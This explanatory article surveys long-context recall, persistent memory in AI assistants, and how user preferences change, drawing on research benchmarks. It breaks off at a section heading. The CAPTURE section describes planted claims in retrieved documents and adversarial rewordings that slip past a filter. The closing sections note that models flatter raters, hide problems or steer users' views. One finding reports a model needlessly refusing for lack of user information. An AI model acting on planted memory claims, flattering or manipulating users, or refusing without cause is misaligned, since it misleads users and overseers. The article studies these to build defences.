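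It is less clear why the full text does worse. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to a million characters, requires models to cite the sentences they rely on, and attributes the drop to failures in finding the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a drop even when a model has found everything it needs. Both can be true of different tasks. Better search fixes the problem if the difficulty is finding evidence, but if length itself does damage, the assistant also has to discard the text it doesn't need, which is hard to do before it knows what the user will ask next.

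### How far the newest models have improved

Developers now often report a harder test called multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR. In this test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its answer to one of them. This is like asking an assistant to repeat the third of eight restaurant shortlists it has written over the years.

The scores below are for eight such requests in about a million tokens. They come from the trade publication R&D World, the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the software vendor CodingFleet:

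| Model | Score | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | R&D World |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.4 (512,000 tokens and up) | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | R&D World |

The best models of 2026 are far ahead of those from late 2025. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was markedly better at resisting "context rot", the loss of performance as a conversation grows, and a rise in score from 18.5% to 76% supports that. But the next version, Opus 4.7, fell to 32.2%. CodingFleet attributes the drop to "calibration reasons", which doesn't explain much. Evidently, a newer model with the same context window size can be much worse at using it. When Opus 4.6 came out, R&D World warned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's figure and that the test had changed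 between versions, so small differences in the table mean little.

MRCR also leaves out much of what a user needs. It checks whether a model can tell near-identical passages apart and count them, while the clue about the locked office requires an inference. CodingFleet reports that at a million tokens, GPT-5.5 found a single hidden sentence 96% of the time but scored 45.4% on Graphwalks, where a model has to follow links through a large network. Part of that difference arises because a longer Graphwalks input contains a bigger network, which makes the puzzle harder no matter how well the model reads.

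Even a million-token context window fills up on long jobs. Coding agents have usually dealt with this by summarising their work and continuing from the summary, which may omit why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, when used in its coding tool Codex, instead keeps notes as it works and can search its earlier context windows for a requirement missing from the notes. This approach is closer to selecting text than to reading all of it at once.

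### A preference stated many turns ago

A question about a past chat prompts the model to look back, but in ordinary use people usually give no such cue. A user might mention in the morning that they can't stand loud places, ask about spreadsheets for an hour, and then want a restaurant. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called PrefEval to test whether models still apply the earlier preference.

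PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, across 20 everyday topics. In one example, a user who doesn't like jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: the user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mentions it in a conversation about something else. Zhao and colleagues inserted unrelated exchanges from real chatbot logs, up to about 100,000 tokens, before the request. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each answer respected the preference and was still useful. The researchers checked a sample of 200 judgments and found about 5% were wrong.

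With outright statements, accuracy across six models began at roughly 80% when the request came straight after the preference. After five turns it was below 30%, and somewhere between 30 and 300 turns it fell close to zero. The researchers also tried a reminder, a sentence before the request telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference without repeating what it was. On the topic of restaurants for travellers, three stronger models scored as follows:

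| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, about 3,000 tokens, a reminder that contained no new information about the user raised Gemini's rate of following the user's preference from 7% to 91%. Gemini therefore had the preference available but usually didn't apply it without the reminder. At 300 turns, the reminder didn't help Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could no longer find the preference. The reasoning model o1-preview could still find it across 103,000 tokens but used it unprompted only 14% of the time, so a longer or better context window would have helped that model little.

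Accuracy also fell with length in a multiple-choice version of the test. Models had to pick the one option out of four that matched the user's preference, and the question stated that a preference existed. Without a reminder, the best model was right 95% of the time at 200 tokens and 53% at 84,000, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

These scores exaggerate how often a user would be disappointed, because Zhao and colleagues wrote every request so that a generic answer would probably violate the user's preference. Most requests aren't like that. Someone who hates jazz usually gets acceptable travel advice even if the model doesn't take that into account. The models tested were also all from 2024 or earlier.

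Prompting models to use preferences also introduced new errors. Some answers acknowledged the preference and then contradicted it, and others followed a preference the user had never expressed. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes refused to answer, citing a lack of information about the user. Retrieving the five most similar past exchanges worked best for most models, though it also became less accurate in longer conversations.

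Training helped considerably. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest, where it beat retrieval, the best earlier method, without any reminder. Training with ten unrelated turns between the preference and the request also improved its results at 70 turns. The model's size and context window hadn't changed. Much of the original failure was therefore due to learned behavior that training could change.

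*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) is a newer test of the same kind, with longer and more natural conversations. Even capable models did significantly worse as the history grew and as users expressed their preferences less directly, and many failed to bring up relevant preferences on their own in open-ended answers. By contrast, recent models can easily find a preference in a compact profile. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models profiles of about 152 facts and preferences, and every model could recall all the preferences being tested.

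### What more text does not settle

Suppose a model does read its whole window perfectly. Whether it can then book the right dinner depends on what the user's history contains.

The user may never have mentioned the detail the assistant needs. Six months of messages about software bugs won't show that a colleague is vegetarian. Before it can ask, the assistant has to notice that the information is missing, which in a long history means checking everything. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, which tests whether models can tell that a passage is missing, as another task where models do worse as the input gets longer. A model that overlooks a detail, as Sonnet 4 did with the gardening dates, may also ask for something the user has already told it, which is as annoying as not asking when it should.

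The user may also have said two incompatible things. In April they asked for dinners under £40 a head, and in June they wrote that the team deserved somewhere special whatever the price. PrefEval tests this by having the user state one preference and later a conflicting one, which the model should follow. Models followed the later preference more often than when the conversation contained only that preference. Zhao and colleagues suspect that mentioning several preferences draws the model's attention to all of them.

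That is reassuring when the later statement replaces the earlier one. But the June message may have been about one celebration, in which case the £40 limit still applies on Thursday. The dates show which message came last, but not which one the user would want applied to this dinner. A good reader may find a clue in the surrounding messages. Otherwise the assistant has to ask, and it can at least ask a precise question because it has both statements.

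Finally, what the user said may be out of date. "Anna doesn't eat meat" was relevant in March, but Anna left the team in May. A longer window makes this problem more common because it keeps more old statements, and outdated statements look the same as current ones. Models cope fairly well when the user announces the change. In Chroma's chat histories, questions about updated facts were generally the easiest of the three kinds. But people often leave the change implicit, for example by mentioning Anna's leaving party and never returning to the subject of vegetarian food. Li and colleagues found that two of the newest models did no better on changed preferences when given only the relevant conversations than when given the full history. Adding a single sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

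## How persistent memory works and what it adds

A persistent memory system condenses months of conversation into short statements about the user, which are meant to be ready before the user needs them. For example, "The team is over budget" takes about six tokens.

Memory can help models if it keeps the right details, because models read short texts more reliably than long ones, even though condensing a text can't add information.

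### One remark, six steps

Suppose a user asks for a restaurant in March and adds, "Let's stick to cheap places while we're over budget." The remark could help with a team dinner in September, but first the system has to detect it, select it for storage, reword it, merge it with older entries, retrieve it in September and use it properly in the answer. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 53% of the time.

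When a user doesn't ask the assistant to remember a remark, the system has to recognise that it may matter later. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, each 6 to 249 turns long. Models listed what each conversation revealed about the user, and the researchers compared these lists with ones that human annotators had verified. Every model found a larger share of the facts users stated directly than of those they only implied. The difference was small for DeepSeek-v3.2 (54% and 47%), but GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the direct facts and 0.3% of the implied ones. A weak model may record that a user said "I'm vegetarian" but fail to infer it when a user turns down every steakhouse.

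Saving everything has drawbacks too. Xiao and colleagues measured recall, the share of the facts annotators listed that a system saved, and precision, the share of saved entries that matched one of those facts. Mem0, which did little for the split requests described earlier, uses a language model to extract facts from each exchange, compare them with similar stored facts, and add, change or delete entries. It reached 69% recall and 45% precision. EverMemOS saved 93% of the facts, but 19 out of 20 of its entries matched none of them. Some of those entries may be true and even useful, but the system has to pick out the remark about the budget from among them all.

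What deserves saving to memory is partly a matter of opinion. Two annotators agreed with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, was not far below that, scoring 0.67 against the final lists. But it had an advantage, because it wrote the first draft of those lists and later judged the models' answers.

Next the system rewords the remark, perhaps as "Prefers cheap places". This drops the condition, the date and the fact that the user was talking about work. Nobody will notice while the team is over budget, since both versions lead to the same booking. The error shows up when the budget recovers, or when the user wants a restaurant for a wedding anniversary. Losing the remark altogether would have been better in those cases, because an assistant with no information about price might ask, and one that has read "Prefers cheap places" has no obvious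 reason to.

A longer entry, such as "Wants cheap places for team dinners while the team is over budget (said on 3 March)", would avoid this. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, a French article on AI memory, similarly advises people to date anything that changes and to keep the document that justifies a rule. AlpsBench entries include the user's exact statement, a category and a confidence level. The extra detail uses a few more tokens per entry, which is a small drawback compared with a wrong booking.

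Merging entries can introduce further errors. If an entry from January says that the user loved a tasting menu with clients, a careless merge might produce "Likes good food at low prices", which the user never said. In AlpsBench's updating task, models received stored memories and a new conversation and had to decide what to keep, add or change. GPT-5.2 did best with an F1 of 0.78, and three other models scored at least 0.75. Xiao and colleagues see this as a ceiling that even the strongest models hit. But annotators agreed at only 0.84 on this task, so part of the ceiling probably comes from cases where reasonable people would update the memory differently. GPT-5.2 also generated the new conversations for this task, so they are less natural than the rest of the benchmark.

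In September the system has to find the entry again. "Book somewhere for the team dinner" has no words in common with "Prefers cheap places", which is a problem for a search that matches words. AlpsBench tested retrieval by hiding one relevant memory among up to 1,000 others:

| Retriever | Found among 100 others | Found among 1,000 others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 89% |
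| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 53% |

With the largest memory store, a small model that searches by similarity of meaning found 49% of the relevant memories, and plain word matching found 21%. Many memory systems use these two kinds of search because they are fast and need little computation. A capable language model does far better, but it has to read every entry for each search. The other memories in the test were chosen at random, while a real user's store may hold ten similar entries about restaurants, so retrieval is probably harder in practice.

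Memory can also be less useful when a system retrieves too little of it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically received only six entries before each task. Those six included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when the store contained it.

Finally, the model has to use what it has retrieved. The PrefEval experiments showed that, without a reminder, models often fail to follow a preference in their context window. Models also commonly apply preferences where they don't belong.

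### Where to keep it

The simplest design is a list of saved facts. ChatGPT's memory worked this way when it launched in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of the current system, ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". ChatGPT would probably have missed the remark about the budget. OpenAI also found that saved entries tended to become wrong or irrelevant over time. Such a list can be worse than no memory. In a test cited in Bronsdon (2026), *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, an agent that only added entries scored 0.21 after facts had changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent without memory.

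Another design stores the conversations themselves and searches them when a request comes in. This keeps the remark's original wording, including its condition, and the system doesn't have to predict in March what will matter in September. But the answer then depends on what the search finds. If the user wrote in July that the budget was back to normal and the search finds only the March message, the assistant will get the wrong answer from a real but outdated message.

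In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and writes memories without the user asking. At first it supplemented the saved list, but the June 2026 version works without it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. The process also updates entries, so after a trip "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

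Each time a system rewrites a profile, it may fix an entry or damage one. Suppose it rewrites the profile every week from the previous version alone, and each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping the condition "while we're over budget". The condition then has a 35% chance of surviving the year. A system that goes back to the original chats can restore a lost condition. Rereading them takes more computing, which is a constraint for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI says it had to cut the computing needed for free users to about a fifth before it could offer them the feature.

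Agents can also keep files for themselves. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Memory tool*, describes a directory where Claude can create, read, change and delete files that persist between sessions. Claude automatically checks this directory before starting a task and opens only the files it needs, so the rest don't take up space in the context window. Letta (2025), a company that makes memory software, argues that agents handle plain files better than elaborate databases because training on programming tasks gave them a lot of practice with files.

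These designs can work together. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) distinguishes several layers of memory. Park's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists them as the original transcripts, the agent's selected notes, an organised collection such as a wiki, and a short text that the agent receives at the start of every session. For the budget remark, the short text could say that the user has given instructions about restaurant prices, a note could give the details, and the transcript could show what the user wrote. The text given at the start of each session has to stay short, and a mistake in it affects every later task.

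### What an agent chooses to write down

Anthropic studied how models choose what to save by having them play the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. The fullest account of the results is in Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. After about 10,000 steps, the older model Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files containing nearly a million characters, and it had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had ten files with about 43,000 characters and had won four badges. (One blog post gives the number as nine, but three other accounts say ten.)

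Sonnet 3.7 often opened a separate file for each battle, object and character. The game kept changing, so these notes soon became outdated. At one point the model spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files. Fable 5 wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not what it could see on the screen, such as its money and map position.

This suggests that personal memory, too, should store what the assistant can't look up elsewhere. An assistant with access to the calendar doesn't need to store the date of the dinner, but it does need to store why the user avoided expensive restaurants in March. The comparison is weak evidence that fewer notes improve performance, though, because, as Thomas points out, it covers one game per model, and Fable 5 is so much more capable that it would probably have won more badges with any notes.

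In another run, a single wrong note caused repeated failures. Claude had to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. It had noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building it concluded that it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times without reaching the next city. The researchers then had the model review its notes against the word-for-word record of the session. It found and corrected the mistake, then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

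The correction was possible because the record contained the evidence. A similar review could reveal that "Prefers cheap places" originally applied only while the user's budget was tight. But unless the user mentioned that the budget has since recovered, the review would miss it.

Anthropic also tested an organised store of knowledge on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought. The documents contained 420 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 420 times. Over 128 sessions, agents wrote and improved a wiki based on them. On 25 test questions, answers that used only the wiki went from meeting 13% of the grading criteria to meeting 48%. Search alone met 53%, and search plus the wiki met 61% while using about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The eight-point gain over search alone is modest for a sample of 25 questions. According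 to Lorica, the gain was larger on questions about mergers, which required facts from several documents (87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone). Facts about a person are often scattered in the same way, but company documents are a poor proxy for preferences that someone has only partly stated.

More capable models seem to need less guidance on how to use memory. Lorica reports that stronger models often did better with a broad goal than with detailed rules about what to save. One older model in these experiments scored 0.364 at first and 0.641 after the researchers gave it clearer directions, so its original score was low partly because it lacked guidance on how to use its memory.

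### Whether answers improve

One of OpenAI's examples shows how memory can reduce the specification gap. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it identifies the user's camera, housing and two brands of flash, and explains that each brand needs a different trigger. It would otherwise have had to ask several questions to learn what equipment the user had.

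OpenAI tested versions of ChatGPT's memory from different years on three abilities. The Decoder reports that factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Preference following rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. Staying current, measured with questions whose right answer changes over time, rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. These figures all come from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

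The recall test checks whether an answer correctly uses a relevant fact about the user. The preference test checks, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Memory is supposed to affect the answer in both tests, and the announcement doesn't describe one where the best answer would leave a memory out. A system that brought up the user's preferences at every opportunity might therefore still score well. Even on questions chosen to need memory, ChatGPT followed fewer than three quarters of preferences.

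Researchers outside the large AI companies also share a common test, LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Its 500 questions are about long chat histories. Some ask for a fact from one conversation, while others require the system to combine several conversations, work out dates, use the latest version of a fact or recognise that the user never mentioned the answer. The 306 questions in Chroma's comparison of full histories and short extracts came from this benchmark.

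Scores on LongMemEval have risen quickly. The memory system Zep reached 71.2% in January 2025, EverMemOS reached 83.0% about a year later, and a system from the software company Mastra reached 94.87% in early 2026. Each developer reported its own score, and the systems used different language models, so better memory accounts for only part of the rise. Most of the benchmark's questions also ask directly about the past, but a user who wants a restaurant doesn't usually ask what they said about their budget in March.

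AlpsBench tests how systems use memory in requests where the user doesn't give such a cue. It compared seven memory systems, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, with the same model reading the conversation itself. The table gives the success rates for four of the systems:

| System | Uses facts about the user | Follows preferences | Separates role-play from reality | Respects stated limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
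| No memory system | 41% | 50% | 26% | 79% |
| EverMemOS | 72% | 79% | 17% | 73% |
| MemoryOS | 39% | 52% | 15% | 79% |
| A-Mem | 29% | 54% | 22% | 85% |
| Mem0 | 26% | 41% | 16% | 80% |

Of the seven, only EverMemOS used facts about the user better than GPT-4.1-mini did from the conversation alone. All seven gave less emotionally appropriate answers and were worse at separating role-play from reality. For example, a middle-aged professional who once pretended to be a student might find a student's details in a draft of their CV.

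These results don't support a simple rule about how much to store. EverMemOS saved far more irrelevant entries than any other system but did best at using facts and preferences. Mem0 had the best balance of precision and recall, yet it used both facts and preferences less well than a model without a memory system. A-Mem and LightMem saved more than 80% of the annotators' facts but used facts about the user poorly, so high recall isn't enough either. Retrieval and the wording of entries probably matter too, but the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

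The memory systems would probably have done better with a different language model. GPT-4.1-mini missed nearly all implied facts when it extracted memories itself, and a more capable model might write better entries and use them more carefully. The conversations were also short enough for the model to read in full. Memory is more useful when the history is too long for that or when the assistant would otherwise start with no information about the user.

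In Anthropic's database experiment, Claude answered a series of questions about the same database, each in a new session, either with or without notes from earlier sessions. Park reports that memory raised the average score from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. Both models are recent and strong, so greater capability hadn't made the notes redundant. However, Claude received the correct solution after every answer, which made it easy to learn what to write down. Users rarely give such clear feedback; for example, someone who disliked a restaurant the assistant booked may just book the next one themselves.

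### What users can see, correct and delete

Users can catch some of these errors if they can read what the system has stored. A user could look through the separate entries in ChatGPT's original list and find "Prefers cheap places". The newer system has a summary page where users can review the main points, add or update information, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. The Decoder reports that each entry has the options "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again", and that users can switch off saved memories and references to past chats separately.

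A summary of memories is easier to read than hundreds of entries, but it may omit the one causing trouble. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail. "Don't mention this again" sounds like an instruction about what ChatGPT says, not a request to delete the information. Deletion is harder when a system builds a profile from past chats. If it removes the entry "Prefers cheap places" but keeps the conversation it came from, the next rewrite of the profile could add the entry again unless the system also records that the user rejected it.

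ChatGPT can help by showing in its answer which memories it used. In OpenAI's example of a trip to Singapore, ChatGPT begins by listing the user's "known constraints", including good air conditioning and quiet dinners. It later ranks the city's food halls low because the user dislikes cramped seating. A user who would accept cramped seating for the food can see the assumption and correct it.

Developers who use Anthropic's tools have more control. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that they can read and edit each memory directly and that every change leaves a permanent version they can go back to. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that a log shows which agent and session each memory came from. A developer could use this log to trace "Prefers cheap places" back to the conversation in March and find the missing condition. Whether the product's users can do the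 same depends on what the developer shows them.

Users still have to think of checking the memory file. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling a research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Later, much of the useful work in his field began to appear as preprints and company papers, which the tool left out for months without reporting an error. He became suspicious because colleagues kept sending him papers the tool should have found, and he discovered the old instruction when he read the memory file. By his account, asking the tool to state its rules wouldn't have revealed it.

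## How users' preferences change over time

Illingworth's old rule failed because his field changed, though he still wanted the same thing. In other cases users come to want something different, and an assistant often can't tell from one message which has happened.

### One request, five explanations

Suppose our user's stored profile includes "Likes lively places", and in September the user writes, "Somewhere quiet for the team dinner this time." Whatever the reason, the assistant should book a quiet restaurant for Thursday. The reason matters for what it should remember, and so for what it should suggest in October:

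| What has happened | Example | What to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting change | The user now finds noise tiring and expects that to continue | "Prefers quiet places", with the date, in place of the old entry |
| Passing mood | The user has had a bad week | Nothing, or a note that expires after Thursday |
| New circumstances, same preference | A new colleague is hard of hearing, and the user still wants everyone to enjoy the evening | The reason, so that the entry lapses if the colleague leaves |
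| Discovery | The last dinner happened to be quiet, and the user realised they had never liked the noise | The new preference, and a warning about anything inferred from the old one |
| Preference formed on the spot | The assistant had asked "Lively or quiet?" and the user had no view until then | The answer and the question, marked as weak evidence |

"This time" suggests a mood or a temporary circumstance, but people use the phrase loosely. The assistant could ask, "Just this once, or from now on?" The user can answer in a second, and the assistant would then usually know what to book in October. If it doesn't ask, it should save the user's exact words with the date and keep the old entry until it has more evidence.

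A user who discovers a preference they already had will make the same bookings as one whose preference has lastingly changed, but the discovery also casts doubt on the assistant's older conclusions. The user may never have enjoyed the crowded tapas bar and may have gone there because colleagues liked it. In that case, "Likes tapas", which the assistant inferred from those earlier bookings, may be wrong too.

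A change of preference can be hard to tell from a change of circumstances. Li and colleagues cite a 1977 paper in which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker treat tastes as stable and attribute apparent changes to accumulated experience. On Stigler and Becker's view, the user who now wants quiet has the same tastes as before but more experience of loud dinners. An assistant can leave this question open as long as it can determine whether the old preference would return if circumstances changed back, as it would if the colleague left.

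Psychological research, including Paul Slovic's 1995 paper *The construction of preference*, suggests that people partly construct their preferences when they need them. The way an assistant asks about a preference can therefore affect the answer. A user asked "Lively or quiet?" might say "quiet" even though they would have picked the lively restaurant from two photographs.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, adds that people sometimes have no complete ranking of their options because they haven't decided how to weigh one value against another. It acknowledges that in narrow decisions, such as planning a trip or buying groceries, people usually do know how to trade quality against price. A team dinner is mostly that kind of decision, so an assistant can generally trust the user's answer for Thursday and still doubt that it will hold in October.

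### How often preferences move

There is little direct evidence on how often everyday preferences change. Earlier studies mostly followed broad personality traits over years. To make the simulated users in HorizonBench realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings.

At each survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about things like spicy food, crowds and risk. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those. Two weeks later they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again.

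The researchers had all six preference ratings from before and after 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of these events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points, the distance from strongly liking something to feeling neutral about it. This share depends heavily on the threshold. It is 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with four.

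An assistant usually needs to know about one preference, and the chance that a particular preference has moved is lower than 17.5%. In the events counted in that figure, an average of 2.61 of the six preferences moved by three points or more, so each preference had about a 7.6% chance of moving (0.175 × 2.61/6). The true chance is somewhat higher because this calculation leaves out events that moved only one preference or all six.

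The study doesn't show that the events caused these changes, because people's ratings also fluctuate when nothing has happened, and the 17.5% includes that fluctuation. A second rating after two weeks also can't distinguish a lasting change from a mood. All but one of the 160 participants were aged 18 to 39, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, so a study of older people with children might find quite different rates.

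Participants also predicted their own ratings, at first for up to 12 weeks ahead. People often expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will, which economists call projection bias. If participants showed this bias, their predicted ratings would change less over the 12 weeks than their real ones did. Li and colleagues have released the predictions so that researchers can test this. If projection bias applies, a user who says "always book quiet places from now on" means it but is probably too confident. Asking users to set an expiry date for each preference would then produce dates that are too late.

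### When to ask again

Suppose, for illustration, that a stored preference has a 2% chance of changing each month. The chance that it is out of date after n months is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

After a year, about a fifth of such entries (21.5%) would be wrong. If acting on a wrong entry is ten times as bad for the user as answering a question, the assistant should ask again once the chance that the entry is wrong exceeds 10%. That chance is 9.6% after five months and 11.4% after six, so the assistant should ask again at six months.

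When to ask about a preference depends on how likely it is to change. A preference with a 0.2% chance of changing each month, as a lifelong diet might have, doesn't reach the threshold for asking for more than four years. News about the user can also justify asking sooner. If a relevant new experience adds a one-off 7.6% chance of change to the 2% a month, asking is worthwhile from the second month.

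An assistant that applied this rule to every entry as it came due would ask a user with 150 stored preferences about 300 questions a year, which is too many. An outdated preference does no harm until a request depends on it, so the assistant can wait until the user wants a restaurant before asking whether they still like quiet ones.

### Real changes, passing remarks and false entries

In the cases so far, the user made the new statement and meant it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations. In week six, it reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be sarcastic about a long answer. Someone else may have planted the sentence in a document the assistant retrieved, hoping to make the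 assistant paste in code without review.

A simple system might trust the newest statement, or trust only what arrives in the user's own messages. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that looks only at how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new statement came through:

$$\text{planted claims accepted} + \text{genuine changes rejected} \ge 1 - \delta$$

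Both terms on the left are error rates. δ measures how different planted and genuine statements look in those two respects, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if they never overlap. In 480 matched pairs of conversations, the researchers estimated δ at 0.34, so the error rates had to add up to at least 66%. A system that trusted only the user's own channel accepted 21% of planted claims and rejected 46% of genuine changes, for a total of 67%. To do better, a system needs other evidence, such as whether the user has repeated the new preference or has switched back and forth before.

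The paper's own system, also called CAPTURE, uses the whole history. For each new statement, it can keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, replace it, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't affect answers, and the system discards it after 14 days unless something confirms it. Replacing a long-standing preference requires two convincing statements in separate sessions, or three in one session.

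CAPTURE's confidence in an entry also fades with time unless something confirms it. At the basic rate, confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable preference, a week for one tied to a particular setting, and a day and a half for a passing goal. That seems too fast for some stable preferences. Confidence in "Anna doesn't eat meat" would fall to less than 3% of its original level after a year in which nobody mentioned it. The system could still retrieve the entry, because confidence makes up only a fifth of the retrieval score.

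Hossain and colleagues compared several systems on 480 invented conversations with 96 simulated users:

| System | Genuine changes followed | False updates from sarcasm, typos or weak hints | Planted claims followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the newest statement | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Replaces old entries but keeps past versions | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Trusts only the user's own channel | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
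| Standard network trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on labelled examples, since the standard network gets close to CAPTURE without its special design. When users had different preferences in different settings, such as quiet team dinners and lively evenings with friends, CAPTURE correctly narrowed the old preference in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for the system that replaces old entries.

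CAPTURE's advantage against planted claims is fragile. When attackers used its published weights to search for wordings that would get past it, their success rate rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. The rule that trusts only the user's own channel let through 22.1% under a similar attack, and the difference between 24.7% and 22.1% could be due to chance.

Hossain and colleagues also studied forty people, who each had four to six sessions over two to three weeks with an assistant that had no memory. After every session, the participants labelled each preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or incorrect. The researchers then replayed these histories to each memory system and planted six claims per person.

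CAPTURE's answers beat those of a model without personalisation 67.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the system that replaces old entries, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. CAPTURE followed 12% of the planted claims and the other system followed 28%. In a blind comparison, participants rated CAPTURE's answers 4.1 out of 5 on average and the other system's 3.8.

These histories come from real people, so they are better evidence than invented conversations. But none of the participants actually used CAPTURE's memory, and three weeks is too short to see many lasting changes. When CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, it received the participant's own label as the answer, so every question got a usable answer. Participants also labelled only what the software had extracted, so the study can't show how many changes the software missed.

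Real answers are less reliable, and this affects when a question is worth asking. If a wrong action costs one unit, Hossain and colleagues show that an assistant should ask when

$$e > \kappa + \varepsilon$$

where e is the chance of being wrong without asking, κ is the cost of the question and ε is the chance that the answer misleads. In the ageing example κ is 0.1. If 8% of answers are misleading, as in the researchers' simulated conversations, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%, and asking pays from the tenth month instead of the sixth.

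### When the earlier and later self disagree

An assistant could know exactly what the user wanted at every moment and still not know what to do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would defeat her earlier request, which she made because she expected to be tempted.

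Carroll and colleagues represent this with a reward function R, a score for what happens, that depends on the person's state of mind θ. If $x_t$ is what happens at step t, an assistant can add up the scores in several ways, including these:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(x_t)$$

The initial version scores everything by what the person wanted at the start, the real-time version by what they want at each moment, and the final version by what they want at the end. All three give the same result if preferences never change, and most training methods assume they don't.

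Scoring an assistant by its user's initial preferences can trap the user in them. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns its user's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them. This way of scoring can also make people miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

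Judging an assistant by the person's final preferences relies on hindsight, which is often wiser. But it ignores every objection the person had along the way, and it rewards the assistant for changing their mind by any means. Carroll and colleagues compare it to training with human feedback, because raters judge an answer only after reading it. A model can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding a problem.

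### When the assistant causes the change

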